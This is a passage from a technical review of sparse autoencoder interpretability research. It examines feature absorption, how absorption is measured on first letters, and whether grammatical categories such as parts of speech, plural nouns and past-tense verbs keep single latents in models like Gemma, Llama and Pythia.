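We can't use stitching to tell whether a grammatical category has survived, because absorption barely affects what stitching measures. In the earlier example, with plural direction $p$ and word direction $d$, a general plural latent that has stopped firing on "dogs" still has the decoder direction $p$, so it matches the old plural latent perfectly. The absorbing latent, with direction $(p+d)/\sqrt{2}$, has a similarity of 0.707 to the old plural latent, almost exactly at the threshold. Adding the absorbing latent to the smaller dictionary leaves the squared error on "dogs"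 at 1, because the reconstruction gains the missing $d$ but now includes $p$ twice.

A more direct test measures how well the single best latent identifies a known property at each dictionary size. Leask and colleagues did this on eight datasets, with properties such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text. They found no general trend, because accuracy changed with size differently on each dataset. Another of their tests, targeted probe perturbation, deletes the latents most relevant to one class and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. Scores mostly fell as the dictionaries grew. But Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the score also falls as an SAE receives more training, which makes it hard to interpret as a measure of quality. The decline is therefore poor evidence that larger dictionaries handle broad features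 worse.

### "Female words" from 300 latents to 25,000

One category has a general latent in small dictionaries that nearly disappears as they grow. The evidence comes from SAEs with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents, all trained on a four-layer model of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Another SAE, with 25,000 latents, provides a larger comparison.

| Dictionary size | Closest latent to "female words" | Other latents that take over members |
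|---|---|---|
| 300 | Fires on female names, "she", "her" and "girl", and on rarer words such as "aunt", "queen" and "doll" | None identified |
| 1,000 | Looks almost the same, but often skips "Lily" and "Sue" | One for "Sue"; one for "Lily", "Lilly", "Lila" and "Luna" |
| 25,000 | Fires only on variants of "she" | Not listed |

At 1,000 latents, a list of top examples would barely show the change. The "Lily" latent probably supplies the female direction where the general latent does not activate. At 25,000 latents, the latent that best tracks the old category is a pronoun detector.

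The cost argument predicts this sequence, with absorption as a stage between survival and splitting. The category is also close to grammar, since English speakers use the same distinction to choose between "she" and "he". The example was hand-picked, though, and comes from a very small model with a narrow vocabulary. It shows that a category can follow this path, but not how many do.

### Measuring absorption on first letters

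Measuring how common absorption is requires a category whose members are known in advance. Chanin and colleagues grouped words by their first letter, which can be read from the spelling without manual annotation. The model has to have learned each token's first letter, because it receives the token as a single unit rather than as a string of letters.

Chanin and colleagues first had to show that the model represents a token's first letter. They prompted the model for the first letter of each token, after a few worked examples, and recorded the activation at that token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the other 20%. The probe is a simple classifier that takes the whole activation as input and doesn't use the SAE. Each probe provides a direction in the model's activations for a property such as "starts with S", and identifies the tokens on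 which a good latent could be expected to fire.

The next step finds the SAE's main latents for the letter using k-sparse probes, which are classifiers that can use only $k$ latents. The researchers first train a classifier on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, then train a new classifier on the $k$ latents with the largest weights. They raise $k$ one step at a time, up to 15, and count an extra latent as part of a split if it increases the F1 score by more than 0.03. They consider any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 suitable. For the letter L in one SAE, a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and later ones by less than 0.01 each, so L has two main latents, one for capitals and one for lowercase.

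Without this step, a harmless split would look like absorption. If the researchers had kept only the lowercase latent, they would have counted every capital L as a gap.

They then collect the test tokens on which the full probe is right but all the main latents are silent. For each of these tokens, they estimate what would happen to the model's answer if they switched off each active latent in turn. They measure the answer by the score (logit) that the model gives to the correct letter, minus the average score of the wrong letters. A token counts as absorbed if it meets two conditions:

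- The latent with the largest effect on the answer has a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.025 to the probe's direction.
- Its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate for a letter is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{tokens that count as absorbed}}{\text{tokens the full probe correctly assigns to the letter}}.$$

The word "short", which the general S latent misses, shows why the second condition is needed. Switching off the "short" latent had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. This could have been because the latent encodes which word is present. So the researchers removed only the "starts with S" component from its decoder direction and repeated the test. The large effect disappeared, which means the model had been using that component to identify the letter.

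The similarity condition is much less selective. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and about one in nine random directions in a space of that size would have a similarity above 0.025 to any given probe. Chanin and colleagues use this condition only to avoid running the slower test on plainly irrelevant latents.

The measured absorption rate is probably too low. It leaves out tokens where two latents share the absorbed direction and tokens where the general latent still fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. By then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, where it outputs its answer, so changes at the original token no longer affect the result.

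### What the measurements show across sizes

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Absorption is not limited to Gemma Scope's JumpReLU design, since they also found it in L1 and TopK SAEs that they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

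The best sparsity (L0) depends on the category. On average, individual latents matched letters best at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, though no SAE's latents did as well as the full probe. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, while others peaked at around 30 to 50. Nouns are far more common than past-tense verbs, so the two categories may also do best at different sparsities, and a comparison at a single L0 could favour one of them by accident.

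Another experiment tested whether the main latents control what the model does. The researchers switched off the latent for a word's true first letter, switched on the latent for a random letter, and checked whether the model gave the new letter. On average, this worked better with the 16,000-latent dictionaries than with the 65,000-latent ones, as expected if the general latents in wider dictionaries account for less of the letter. But results varied widely between words, and the change worked completely on some and had no effect on others.

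*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) included the metric in a standard benchmark and ran it on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Its version works at every layer and also detects partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. Differences between designs were clearer in larger dictionaries, and Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores.

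According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), the benchmark captures partial absorption by reporting an absorption fraction alongside the all-or-nothing rate. The two measures could differ greatly for a category such as plural nouns. A latent that fires at a tenth of its usual strength on "children" still detects the word, but most of the plural direction comes from elsewhere.

A low absorption score does not always mean that a broad feature has survived. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured absorption for all 26 letters at three widths and again found it more common in wider and sparser SAEs. But in the ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent absorbed the tokens they missed. These SAEs had no real latent for the letter that more specific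 latents could absorb from.

A low absorption rate can mean that the general latent survived or that it never formed, so researchers have to report recall beside it. Suppose the full probe correctly identifies 950 words as starting with a given letter. The main latent fires on 300 of them, and 20 of the other 650 count as absorbed. The absorption rate is only 2%, but the latent misses about two thirds of the words.

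As a partial safeguard, *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a latent as representing a first letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4. This excludes the weakest cases, but a latent with perfect precision can still pass with a recall of just over 0.25.

Scores also vary by chance. Chanin's audit of SAEBench left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure and does not measure overall quality. The audit did cover k-sparse probing, the method that picks out the main latents. On one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, accuracy on the benchmark's standard one-latent test varied enough across random seeds that two single runs would have to differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Using 113 datasets instead of five lowered this threshold to 0.004. A small drop in a plural latent's accuracy between two dictionary sizes would therefore be weak evidence of a real change without repeated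 runs or many more test sets.

### Adapting the metric to plurals and past tense

The steps carry over to grammar, but each depends on some convenience of first letters that grammar lacks.

A word starts with the same letter wherever it appears, so Chanin and colleagues could take their data from the model's vocabulary. A grammar test needs a corpus in which someone has labelled each word in context, because "drinks" is a plural noun in some sentences and a verb in others. The Universal Dependencies collections would work, since many of them record number and tense as well as part of speech. The researcher would still have to decide which words belong in each category. For example, the English collections mark "walked" as past in both "she walked" and "she had walked", but give the second a separate label as a participle. A test of past-tense verbs would probably leave participles out.

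Unlike a vocabulary list, a corpus also repeats words. If "years" appears in both the training and the test sentences, the probe can do well by learning a list of common plurals. Splitting the data by word, with "dog" and "dogs" on the same side, prevents this. Repetition also affects the final rate, so the results should include counts of both distinct words and tokens.

Chanin and colleagues used only single-token words. The same restriction in a grammar test would leave out many rare plurals, which often take several tokens. The training-loss argument predicts that these words are the most likely to stay with the general latent, so excluding them would exaggerate absorption. The test could include them by reading the activation at the last token, where the model has processed the whole word.

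**Ambiguous forms.** The rate includes only words that the probe classifies correctly, which already excludes some ambiguous forms. For example, a good probe should miss "sheep" in "the sheep were grazing", because the cue to number comes after the word. "Drinks" is harder to handle, because the model often has enough context to resolve the ambiguity. It would be best to keep such words and report them separately, since a general latent should keep firing on them longest as the dictionary grows.

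The direction a probe learns for a grammatical category depends on what the category is contrasted with. For first letters, the natural contrast with S is every other letter. But a probe that separates plural nouns from all other tokens can succeed largely by detecting nouns, and a general noun latent would then seem to carry the plural. It is better to contrast plural nouns with singular nouns, using the same nouns on both sides as far as possible, and past-tense verbs with present forms of the same verbs.

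First letters allow a causal test for the absorbing latent because the researcher can prompt the model for the letter. Grammatical number allows a similar test in English. After "The dogs", the researcher can compare the model's scores for "are" and "is", and see which latents at "dogs" contribute to the difference between them. The model predicts the verb at the noun's own position, so this test might also work in late layers, where the first-letter test fails. A past-tense verb has no such regular effect on the next word.

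For tense, an alternative that Chanin and colleagues describe in an appendix is more practical. It drops the causal test and asks how much of the category direction each latent supplies. If $u$ is the probe's direction, the share that latent $i$ supplies on activation $x$ is

$$\text{share}_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot u)}{x \cdot u}.$$

The numerator is the latent's contribution along the probe's direction, and the denominator is the total amount of that direction in the activation. A word counts as absorbed if the main latents supply very little and another latent supplies more than a chosen share. The method can also add up the shares of several absorbing latents. The table uses invented numbers to show how the method would separate different reasons for a gap.

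| Word | Plural direction in the activation | From the general latent | From the strongest other latent | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| years | 10 | 9 | 0.3 | The general latent covers the word |
| children | 10 | 0 | 8 | Absorption |
| dogs | 10 | 4 | 5 | Partial absorption |
| geese | 10 | 0 | 1 | Many latents share the direction, or the SAE fails to reconstruct it |
| sheep, before any cue | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | The model has not marked the word as plural |

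The cutoffs remain a matter of judgement, and without the causal test the result doesn't show that the model uses the direction. A test on "are" and "is" for a sample of nouns could check this for grammatical number.

Nobody appears to have published absorption rates for plural nouns, past-tense verbs or parts of speech. *Tree SAE* still measures absorption and splitting on first letters. *HiPACE* groups its nouns by meaning, and its main measure does not check which words a general latent misses. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closest, applying the share-based method to GPT-2 and extending it beyond first letters to what it calls concept families. It varies sparsity but keeps the dictionary at 24,576 decoder directions, so that comparison does not show what happens to a family as the dictionary grows.

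## Do parts of speech survive as single features in a large dictionary?

Researchers have checked one large dictionary against a full set of part-of-speech tags, and no tag's highest-ranked latent fires on 95% of that tag's words. Coordinating conjunctions, such as "and" and "but", come closest, needing four latents to reach 95%, while adjectives need about 81. The groups for open classes such as nouns and verbs are still much too small for each latent to stand for a single word, so these classes have not split completely into individual words.

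### Ranking latents by their weight in a probe

The evidence comes from Bondielli and colleagues, who ran Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and a public TopK SAE with 131,072 latents on the GUM corpus. GUM contains about 252,000 English words and punctuation marks from genres such as news, academic writing and blogs. Each item has one of the 17 Universal Dependencies part-of-speech tags. At layer 30, close to the model's output, they recorded which latents fired on each word and how strongly.

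For words that span several tokens, the researchers used only the first token. The model processes that token without access to the rest of the word, so its activations there may not identify the word. This choice affects rare nouns and names most, and may make them look more scattered across latents than they are.

For each tag, the researchers trained a probe to separate its words from all others. The probe takes the latents' activations as input and gives each latent a weight, and an L1 penalty pushes most weights to zero. A positive weight means that the latent's firing raises the probability of the tag. They ranked the latents with positive weights from the largest down and measured how much of the tag the top $k$ cover:

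$$\text{coverage}_c(k) = \frac{\text{words with tag } c \text{ on which at least one of the top } k \text{ latents fires}}{\text{all words with tag } c}$$

A tag's group size is the smallest $k$ at which coverage reaches 95%. Coverage is the recall of the whole group and does not account for precision.

The paper gives the size of this group directly for only a few tags, including 34 latents for nouns, 60 for proper nouns and 16 for adpositions (mostly prepositions in English). The other sizes can be calculated by multiplying the number of latents with a non-zero weight by the percentage of them in the group. For verbs, 0.70% of 7,404 latents is about 52.

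| Tag | Class | Words in the training text | Latents with a non-zero weight | Latents for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction ("and") | closed | 5,854 | 645 | 4 |
| Particle ("to", "not") | closed | 4,314 | 1,694 | 8 |
| Determiner ("the") | closed | 14,307 | 2,647 | 11 |
| Numeral | closed | 3,368 | 1,001 | 12 |
| Adposition ("of") | closed | 16,655 | 6,511 | 16 |
| Subordinating conjunction ("if") | closed | 2,878 | 3,762 | 17 |
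| Pronoun | closed | 15,197 | 2,623 | 20 |
| Auxiliary ("is", "will") | closed | 9,682 | 2,651 | 28 |
| Noun | open | 29,289 | 10,043 | 34 |
| Interjection | open | 1,860 | 1,010 | 38 |
| Verb | open | 18,642 | 7,404 | 52 |
| Proper noun | open | 10,144 | 5,252 | 60 |
| Adverb | open | 8,556 | 5,218 | 72 |
| Adjective | open | 11,489 | 8,877 | 81 |
| Punctuation | other | 24,563 | 2,129 | 7 |
| Symbol | other | 281 | 460 | 26 |
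| Unclassified (X) | other | 331 | 916 | 82 |

The group sizes add up to 568. Some latents belong to more than one group, so the groups together contain 498 distinct latents, or 88% of the total, close to the paper's figure of 87%.

These 498 latents are enough to tag text fairly well. A single classifier that chooses among all 17 tags reached a cross-validated accuracy of 0.87 with only these latents. Changing the coverage threshold to leave a third as many latents lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Accuracy fell to 0.69 when the researchers replaced half of the 498 with randomly chosen latents, and to 0.24 when they replaced all of them. Random replacement is a fairly easy test to pass, though, because most latents in a dictionary this large fire rarely. Replacing each latent with one that fires equally often would be a fairer comparison.

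### Dominant latents

For some tags, one latent has a far larger weight than the others. The largest weight is about 5.5 for both determiners and punctuation, 4.3 for coordinating conjunctions and 2.7 for pronouns. Verbs are the only open class with a dominant latent, at 2.2. The top weights for adjectives (0.80), proper nouns (0.77) and adverbs (0.73) are only slightly larger than the next largest.

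A latent's weight measures how much each unit of its activation moves the probe, so a latent that fires weakly needs a larger weight to have the same effect. The weight doesn't measure how many of a tag's words the latent fires on, so a dominant latent isn't necessarily the tag's own latent. The dominant determiner latent, for example, might fire on determiners in general or mainly on "the". The group sizes show only that it covers less than 95% of determiners.

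Verbs show the pattern most suggestive of absorption, with one dominant latent and some fifty others needed to complete its coverage. But the dominant latent could equally cover one kind of verb, such as the forms that follow "to", while the others divide up the rest.

Coverage can't distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose a text has 100 determiners: 55 are "the", 25 are "a", 12 are "this", 4 are "some", 2 are "every" and 2 are "no". In each dictionary below, the three highest-ranked latents fire on "the", "a" and "this" respectively, and only the fourth differs.

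| Dictionary | The fourth latent fires on | Coverage after 1, 2, 3 and 4 latents | Group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | "some" | 55%, 80%, 92%, 96% | 4 |
| Absorption | "some", "every", "no" | 55%, 80%, 92%, 100% | 4 |
| Survival | all six words | 55%, 80%, 92%, 100% | 4 |

The latents are ranked by their weights in the probe, but a latent that fires strongly can contribute a lot to the probe's output with a small weight. A latent that fires on every determiner, and so could cover the tag alone, may therefore rank fourth in a group of four, which could explain the last row. For the same reason, the 34 latents for nouns are not necessarily the smallest set that would cover 95% of nouns.

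### Few word forms or real abstraction?

Closed classes need about 15 latents on average and open classes about 56. Bondielli and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to vocabulary size, since a class with few fixed forms needs few latents even if each one responds to a single form. For example, latents for "and", "or" and "but" would cover nearly all coordinating conjunctions with little abstraction. They therefore warn against concluding that the model represents determiners more compactly and abstractly than adjectives.

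Their controlled sentences support the warning. In templates where the determiner was always "the", the same share of determiner latents fired every time. This share varied only in templates that alternated between "a" or "an" and no article. For auxiliaries, the share had two peaks, one for "have" and one for "had".

Other dictionaries also have many latents for single closed-class words. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) lists more than 50 latents that respond specifically to "the", found by searching the latent descriptions for one layer of a public dictionary. This is compatible with a group of only 11 for determiners in Llama-3-8B, because the count stops once coverage reaches 95%. The determiner probe gave non-zero weights to 2,647 latents, and an unknown number of those could be further latents for "the" in particular contexts.

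Vocabulary size explains the open classes less well. If a tag's group grew with the number of different words, nouns should need the most latents, but they need 34 to reach 95% coverage, compared with 72 for adverbs and 81 for adjectives. If each latent fired on only one noun, 34 would be too few. Among 1,000 nouns whose frequencies fall as 1/rank, the rule used earlier for plurals, latents for the 34 most common would cover 55% of the tokens, and reaching 95% would take nearly 700. At least some of the noun latents must therefore fire on many different nouns.

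So nouns cannot have split completely into latents for individual words in this dictionary, and the same reasoning applies to verbs, adjectives and proper nouns. This fits the earlier prediction that closed classes split before open ones. The result doesn't establish that any of these latents is specific to nouns, because a latent that fires on many nouns may also fire on many verbs.

### How specific the groups are

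In sentences that the researchers held out when selecting the groups, each tag's group still fired on 92% to 99% of the words with that tag, except for symbols (89%) and the unclassified tag (73%). But these sentences come from the same corpus and share much of its vocabulary, so latents for individual common words would pass this test too.

The groups are much less exclusive than they are complete. Let $M_{c,c'}$ be the share of words with tag $c$ on which at least one latent from the group for tag $c'$ fires. The distinctiveness of a tag is then

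$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}.$$

Nouns would have a distinctiveness of 1 if only the noun group fired on them, and 1/17 (about 0.06, the chance level) if all 17 groups fired on every noun. The average over tags is 0.27. Nouns score 0.336, and their own group fires on 94.9% of them, so the sum in the denominator is about 2.8. This means a typical noun activates latents from its own group and about two others. Interjections score 0.093, and a typical one activates latents from about ten groups.

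Bondielli and colleagues describe a score of 1 as meaning that a group fires only on its own tag, but the formula measures which groups fire on a given tag's words. If the noun group also fired on adjectives, the adjective score would fall but the noun score would not. A high noun score therefore doesn't guarantee that the noun latents have good precision.

A second test measures precision directly, but only on short artificial sentences. The researchers put 160 nouns and 20 verbs into templates such as "I see the dog" and "I walk", some with an added adjective, adverb or full stop. They counted a tag as predicted whenever any latent in its group fired. Average recall was 0.94, but precision was only 0.19, which means the groups for about five tags fired on each word.

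Part of this comes from word position rather than grammar. Some latents fire on whatever word begins a sentence, and when the researchers put "1." in front, these latents fired on the numeral instead of "I". The first word makes up half of the template "I walk", so the effect is far larger here than in ordinary text. Precision rose from 0.16 to 0.19 as they lengthened the template, as expected if the first word caused some of the errors.

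The remaining overlap is more informative. Some adjective latents fired in "There is a dog", which has no adjective, and more fired when the researchers added "loyal". In the corpus, the verb group also fired on nouns with the same form as a verb, such as "drink" in "the drink". A latent that fires on "drink" in both roles tracks the word rather than its part of speech. Latents for subordinating conjunctions similarly overlap with those for prepositions, and the two categories share words such as "after" and "since". The paper does not report how often the latents separate the two uses of such words, which would be the best available evidence of abstraction.

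### How much the words alone explain

A probe with thousands of inputs could succeed by memorising which words have which tag. To estimate this effect, Bondielli and colleagues assigned each distinct word a random tag, used that tag wherever the word appeared, and retrained the probe. A probe that only memorised words would do equally well on real and random tags. Accuracy was 0.88 on real tags and 0.54 on random tags, and they conclude that word identity plays a minor role.

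That conclusion may hold better for open classes than for closed ones. Punctuation and closed-class words make up 55% of the training text, and most of them are one of a few very common forms. Memorising just those forms would give an accuracy close to the control's 0.54. The paper doesn't report the control's accuracy by tag, so this is a guess. If it is right, memorisation is enough for determiners and conjunctions and fails mainly on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

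Another of their baselines suggests a larger role for individual words. A probe trained on the model's input embeddings, the vectors tokens have before any layer processes them, also reached 0.88. An embedding contains no context, so "drink" has the same one in "to drink" and "the drink". The probe on the original layer-30 activations, which include context, reached 0.92.

These results are compatible. Embeddings place similar words near one another, so a probe can learn what nouns have in common without memorising each one or using the rest of the sentence. The random tags remove that regularity, so accuracy drops. The latents therefore encode more than a list of words, but their overall accuracy does not show that they use context to distinguish parts of speech.

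### Categories broader than a tag

Layer 30 is an unusual place to look for grammar, because by then the model is preparing to predict the next word. The researchers repeated the main analyses at layers 2 and 15 and found a similar total but a different distribution.

| Measure | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in the union of all groups | 530 | 501 | 498 |
| Latents for nouns | 12 | 38 | 34 |
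| Latents for proper nouns | 22 | 47 | 60 |
| Latents for adpositions | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| Latents for subordinating conjunctions | 7 | 51 | 17 |
| Average distinctiveness | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy with the union only | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The gap between open and closed classes varies by layer. At layer 2, adpositions need six times as many latents as nouns, which need 12. The small noun group doesn't show that the category is more intact at that layer, because distinctiveness is lowest there. The average of 0.15 implies that about six groups fire on a typical word. A few very broad latents would explain both the small noun group and the low distinctiveness.

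Latents of this kind also exist in Gemma 2 2B. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents in Gemma Scope SAEs for that model that are active on more than 10% of tokens. They compared the latents' firing with simplified part-of-speech tags on about 200,000 tokens of the Brown Corpus, an older collection of American English, using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

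Most single part-of-speech tags predicted the latents' firing poorly. When the researchers merged nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one class of "meaningful words", the AUC rose to about 0.8 for many of these latents in early layers. Nouns and proper nouns together also predicted firing fairly well, and verbs did worse. One latent in layer 3 appeared to fire selectively on proper nouns.

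These frequently firing latents survive despite the sparsity penalty. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of such latents from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what was left, the new SAE formed far fewer frequently firing latents. This suggests that they reflect something in the model rather than an accident of training. The early-layer latents show that a grammatical category can have its own latent in a dictionary with thousands of others, but the category is roughly "content word", which is broader than any of the 17 tags. The analysis used only one dictionary size per layer, so it can't show whether the same latents would respond to narrower categories in a larger dictionary.

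### What the released activations could settle

Bondielli and colleagues have published the layer-30 activations for every word in GUM, matched to its tag. Anyone could use these to distinguish survival, splitting and absorption much better than coverage does, without running the language model again. The first step is to calculate each latent's precision and recall, and the number of different words on which it fires. A general noun latent would then show up whatever its rank.

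The next step is to take the best latent for each tag and calculate its recall separately for each word, from the most common to the rarest. The outcomes predict different patterns:

| Outcome | The best latent fires on | It misses | On the missed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | almost all the tag's words | few words, common or rare | no other latent regularly takes its place |
| Splitting | one word or a narrow set | nearly everything else | other narrow latents fire |
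| Absorption | many different words | mainly common, unambiguous words | a latent specific to the word fires |

A researcher could start with the dominant verb latent. If it fires on hundreds of rare verbs but not on "said" and "know", absorption becomes the likely explanation. To confirm it, the researcher could apply the share-based absorption measure to the latent for "said", using the public decoder directions and a verb direction from a probe on the model's own activations.

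Two further checks would test abstraction. One is to choose the latents on half of the vocabulary and measure coverage on the other half. This would work for nouns and verbs but hardly for determiners, because there are too few to divide. The other is to look only at words that occur with more than one tag, such as "drink", and check whether any latent follows the tag when the word stays the same.

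Limiting each probe to a fixed number of latents would also make it easier to compare single latents with groups. Bhalla and colleagues trained part-of-speech probes on the best 1, 5, 10 and 20 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160m. However, they report accuracy for all tags combined, which could hide differences between a tag that needs one latent and a tag that needs twenty. All their dictionaries also have about 16,000 latents.

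None of these analyses would show that the model uses the latents. A large weight means that a latent helps to predict a tag, but the latent may only be tracking something that accompanies the tag, as the researchers acknowledge. In Pythia-70m, Solinsky and Pakhomov found more latents that marked plural nouns than latents that affected the verb when altered. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) estimates causal effects in Llama-3-8B, using pairs of prompts that differ in a grammatical property to estimate how much the model's output would change if a latent took its value from the other prompt. The same procedure could test whether the model uses the dominant verb latent.

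The activations also come from a single dictionary, so they can't show whether a smaller dictionary would have a single noun latent in place of these 34. Testing that requires at least two dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same layer. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides them for every layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. If nouns are splitting, the best noun latent in the larger dictionary should fire on fewer different nouns than its counterpart in the smaller one. If absorption is the main change, the larger dictionary's latent should still fire on most rare nouns but stop firing on the common ones.

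## Do plural nouns and past-tense verbs keep a feature of their own?

Plural nouns appear to have a main latent in at least two models, though nobody has checked how many plurals it misses. In the embeddings of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, one plural latent affects verb agreement more than any other latent does. In the much smaller Pythia-70m, eight latents have substantial effects on agreement. Researchers have found latents that respond to past tense in several languages, but they have not counted how many it takes to cover the category. No published study appears to vary the dictionary size for either category while keeping the model and layer fixed.

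### Scoring latents by their effect on the verb

Most of the evidence on number comes from Solinsky and Pakhomov, who searched for latents that change the verb form a model produces. Their test sentences come in pairs that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The man in the park" and "The men in the park". Other pairs add a relative clause ("The man that the dog sees") or stop inside one ("The man that the dog"), where the next verb must agree with "dog".

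They first compared each latent's values on singular and plural subjects using Cliff's delta, which is the share of singular–plural comparisons in which the plural value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. They kept latents that scored above 0.7 or below −0.7.

Next, they tested whether changing a latent also changed the model's preference for singular verbs, comparing the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs. Using only "is" and "are" would have been misleading, because a latent could affect those words by making a phrase like "is running" more likely, which has nothing to do with number.

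If $B$ is the preference for singular verbs, the strength of a latent is

$$\text{strength} = \frac{B_{\text{changed}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}.$$

Here $B_{\text{changed}}$ is the preference in the plural sentence after the latent is set to its value in the singular sentence. Suppose $B$ is −1 for the plural sentence and 1.5 for the singular. If changing one latent raises the plural sentence's $B$ to 0.25, the change closes half the gap, so the latent's strength is 0.5. Solinsky and Pakhomov averaged the strength over all the pairs, repeated the measurement in the other direction, and counted a latent as important if either average exceeded 0.2.

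To save computation, they used gradients to choose which latents to test in Pythia-70m. This shortcut missed important latents in the larger models, so for those they tested every latent in the embedding dictionary. Doing the same in Pythia-70m found nothing new, so the shortcut does not explain why the counts differ between models.

### Eight plural latents in Pythia-70m

The main comparison between models uses their input embeddings. The table gives the strength of each Pythia-70m latent when it takes its singular value. The prefix "we" refers to the embedding matrix.

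| Latent | After a relative clause | After a prepositional phrase | Inside a relative clause | Some of its strongest words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| we:97 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.74 | not listed |
| we:365 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.62 | songs, poems, churches, historians |
| we:1173 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.72 | lamps, trucks, batteries, screws |
| we:108 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | women, farmers, voters, companies |
| we:469 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.38 | not listed |
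| we:129 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.42 | not listed |
| we:226 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.26 | not listed |
| we:1972 | 0.20 | 0.20 | below the cut-off | not listed |

Three of the latents divide plural nouns by meaning. Latent we:108 favours people and groups of people, we:1173 favours concrete objects, and we:365 favours art, learning, religion and communication. The words for we:108 include "men" and "people", so it isn't just detecting a final *s*. The words for we:365 include "Music" and the surnames "Richards" and "Davies", which suggests that topic or spelling also contributes.

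The groups overlap. "Students", "teachers" and "artists" are among the strongest words for both we:108 and we:365, and "ghosts" is among those for both we:365 and we:1173. Solinsky and Pakhomov list no words for we:97, the strongest latent in all three types of sentence. It could be a general plural latent alongside the narrower ones, in which case the category has survived and the other latents add detail, or it could favour a fourth group of meanings.

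### What a high strength leaves open

Solinsky and Pakhomov define a latent's value as the dot product of the activation with the latent's decoder direction. This measures how much of that direction is present in the activation, so a latent can have a high value on a noun even if it never fires on that noun.

The earlier example of a merged latent shows why this matters. The activation at "cats" is $p + c$, where $p$ is the plural direction and $c$ is specific to the word, and we can assume the activation at "cat" is $c$ alone. A latent for the word "dogs" has the decoder direction $(p+d)/\sqrt{2}$, where $d$ is specific to "dogs". It does not fire on "cats", but its decoder direction has a dot product of 0.71 with "cats" and 0 with "cat", so it separates the two perfectly. Replacing the plural value with the singular one subtracts $(p+d)/2$ from the activation, which halves the plural component.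 If the effect on the verb is proportional to that component, the "dogs" latent has a strength of 0.5 on a sentence about cats.

The real effects are not proportional, since adding a plural value usually changes the verb less than removing one does. Still, the example shows that the eight latents could have strengths like those in the table while each fires on a small part of the vocabulary. The strengths show that several decoder directions contain a plural component that can affect the verb. We would need the encoder's output on each noun to know which latents cover which words.

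The same score can also miss narrow latents, because a decoder direction that is mostly about one word and only slightly about number would score below 0.2. The latent for "short", for example, was only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the main latent was. In the calculation above, strength depends on the square of the alignment, so a similar plural latent would have about 1/25 of the main latent's strength. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes a similar problem with a different measure that tests each decoder direction separately. When several latents together represent a concept, each carries a weaker signal, so fewer pass a fixed cut-off.

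### One main plural latent in Gemma and Llama

The larger models have fewer important number latents in their embeddings:

| Latent | After a relative clause | After a prepositional phrase | Inside a relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma we:533 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 1.10 |
| Gemma we:18 | 0.34 | – | 0.64 |
| Gemma we:2645 | 0.22 | – | – |
| Llama we:440 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Llama we:936 | 0.21 | 0.21 | – |
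| Llama we:1121 | – | – | 0.33 |
| Llama we:5548 (singular) | – | – | 0.32 |

A dash means the latent is not among those listed for that type of sentence. In each model, one plural latent is strongest throughout (we:533 in Gemma and we:440 in Llama), and two others are weaker. The weaker latents can still matter, since Gemma's we:18 reaches 0.64 inside a relative clause. The strength of 1.10 means changing we:533 in a plural sentence made the model prefer singular verbs slightly more than it did in the matching singular sentence.

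Solinsky and Pakhomov note that the larger models have fewer number latents even though their dictionaries are larger. But their dictionaries may not all be larger, because the paper gives inconsistent sizes for Pythia-70m's. It gives 8,192 latents for the Matryoshka SAEs, the type used for the embeddings. It also says that all its dictionaries are 32 times the model's vector size of 512, which would be 16,384, but elsewhere it gives that product as 32,768. The sizes for Gemma (16,384) and Llama (32,768) are consistent.

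The most specific figure is 8,192, so it is probably the right one for the embeddings. If it is 16,384 instead, Gemma's dictionary is no larger than Pythia's, and if it is 32,768, neither of the other two dictionaries is larger.

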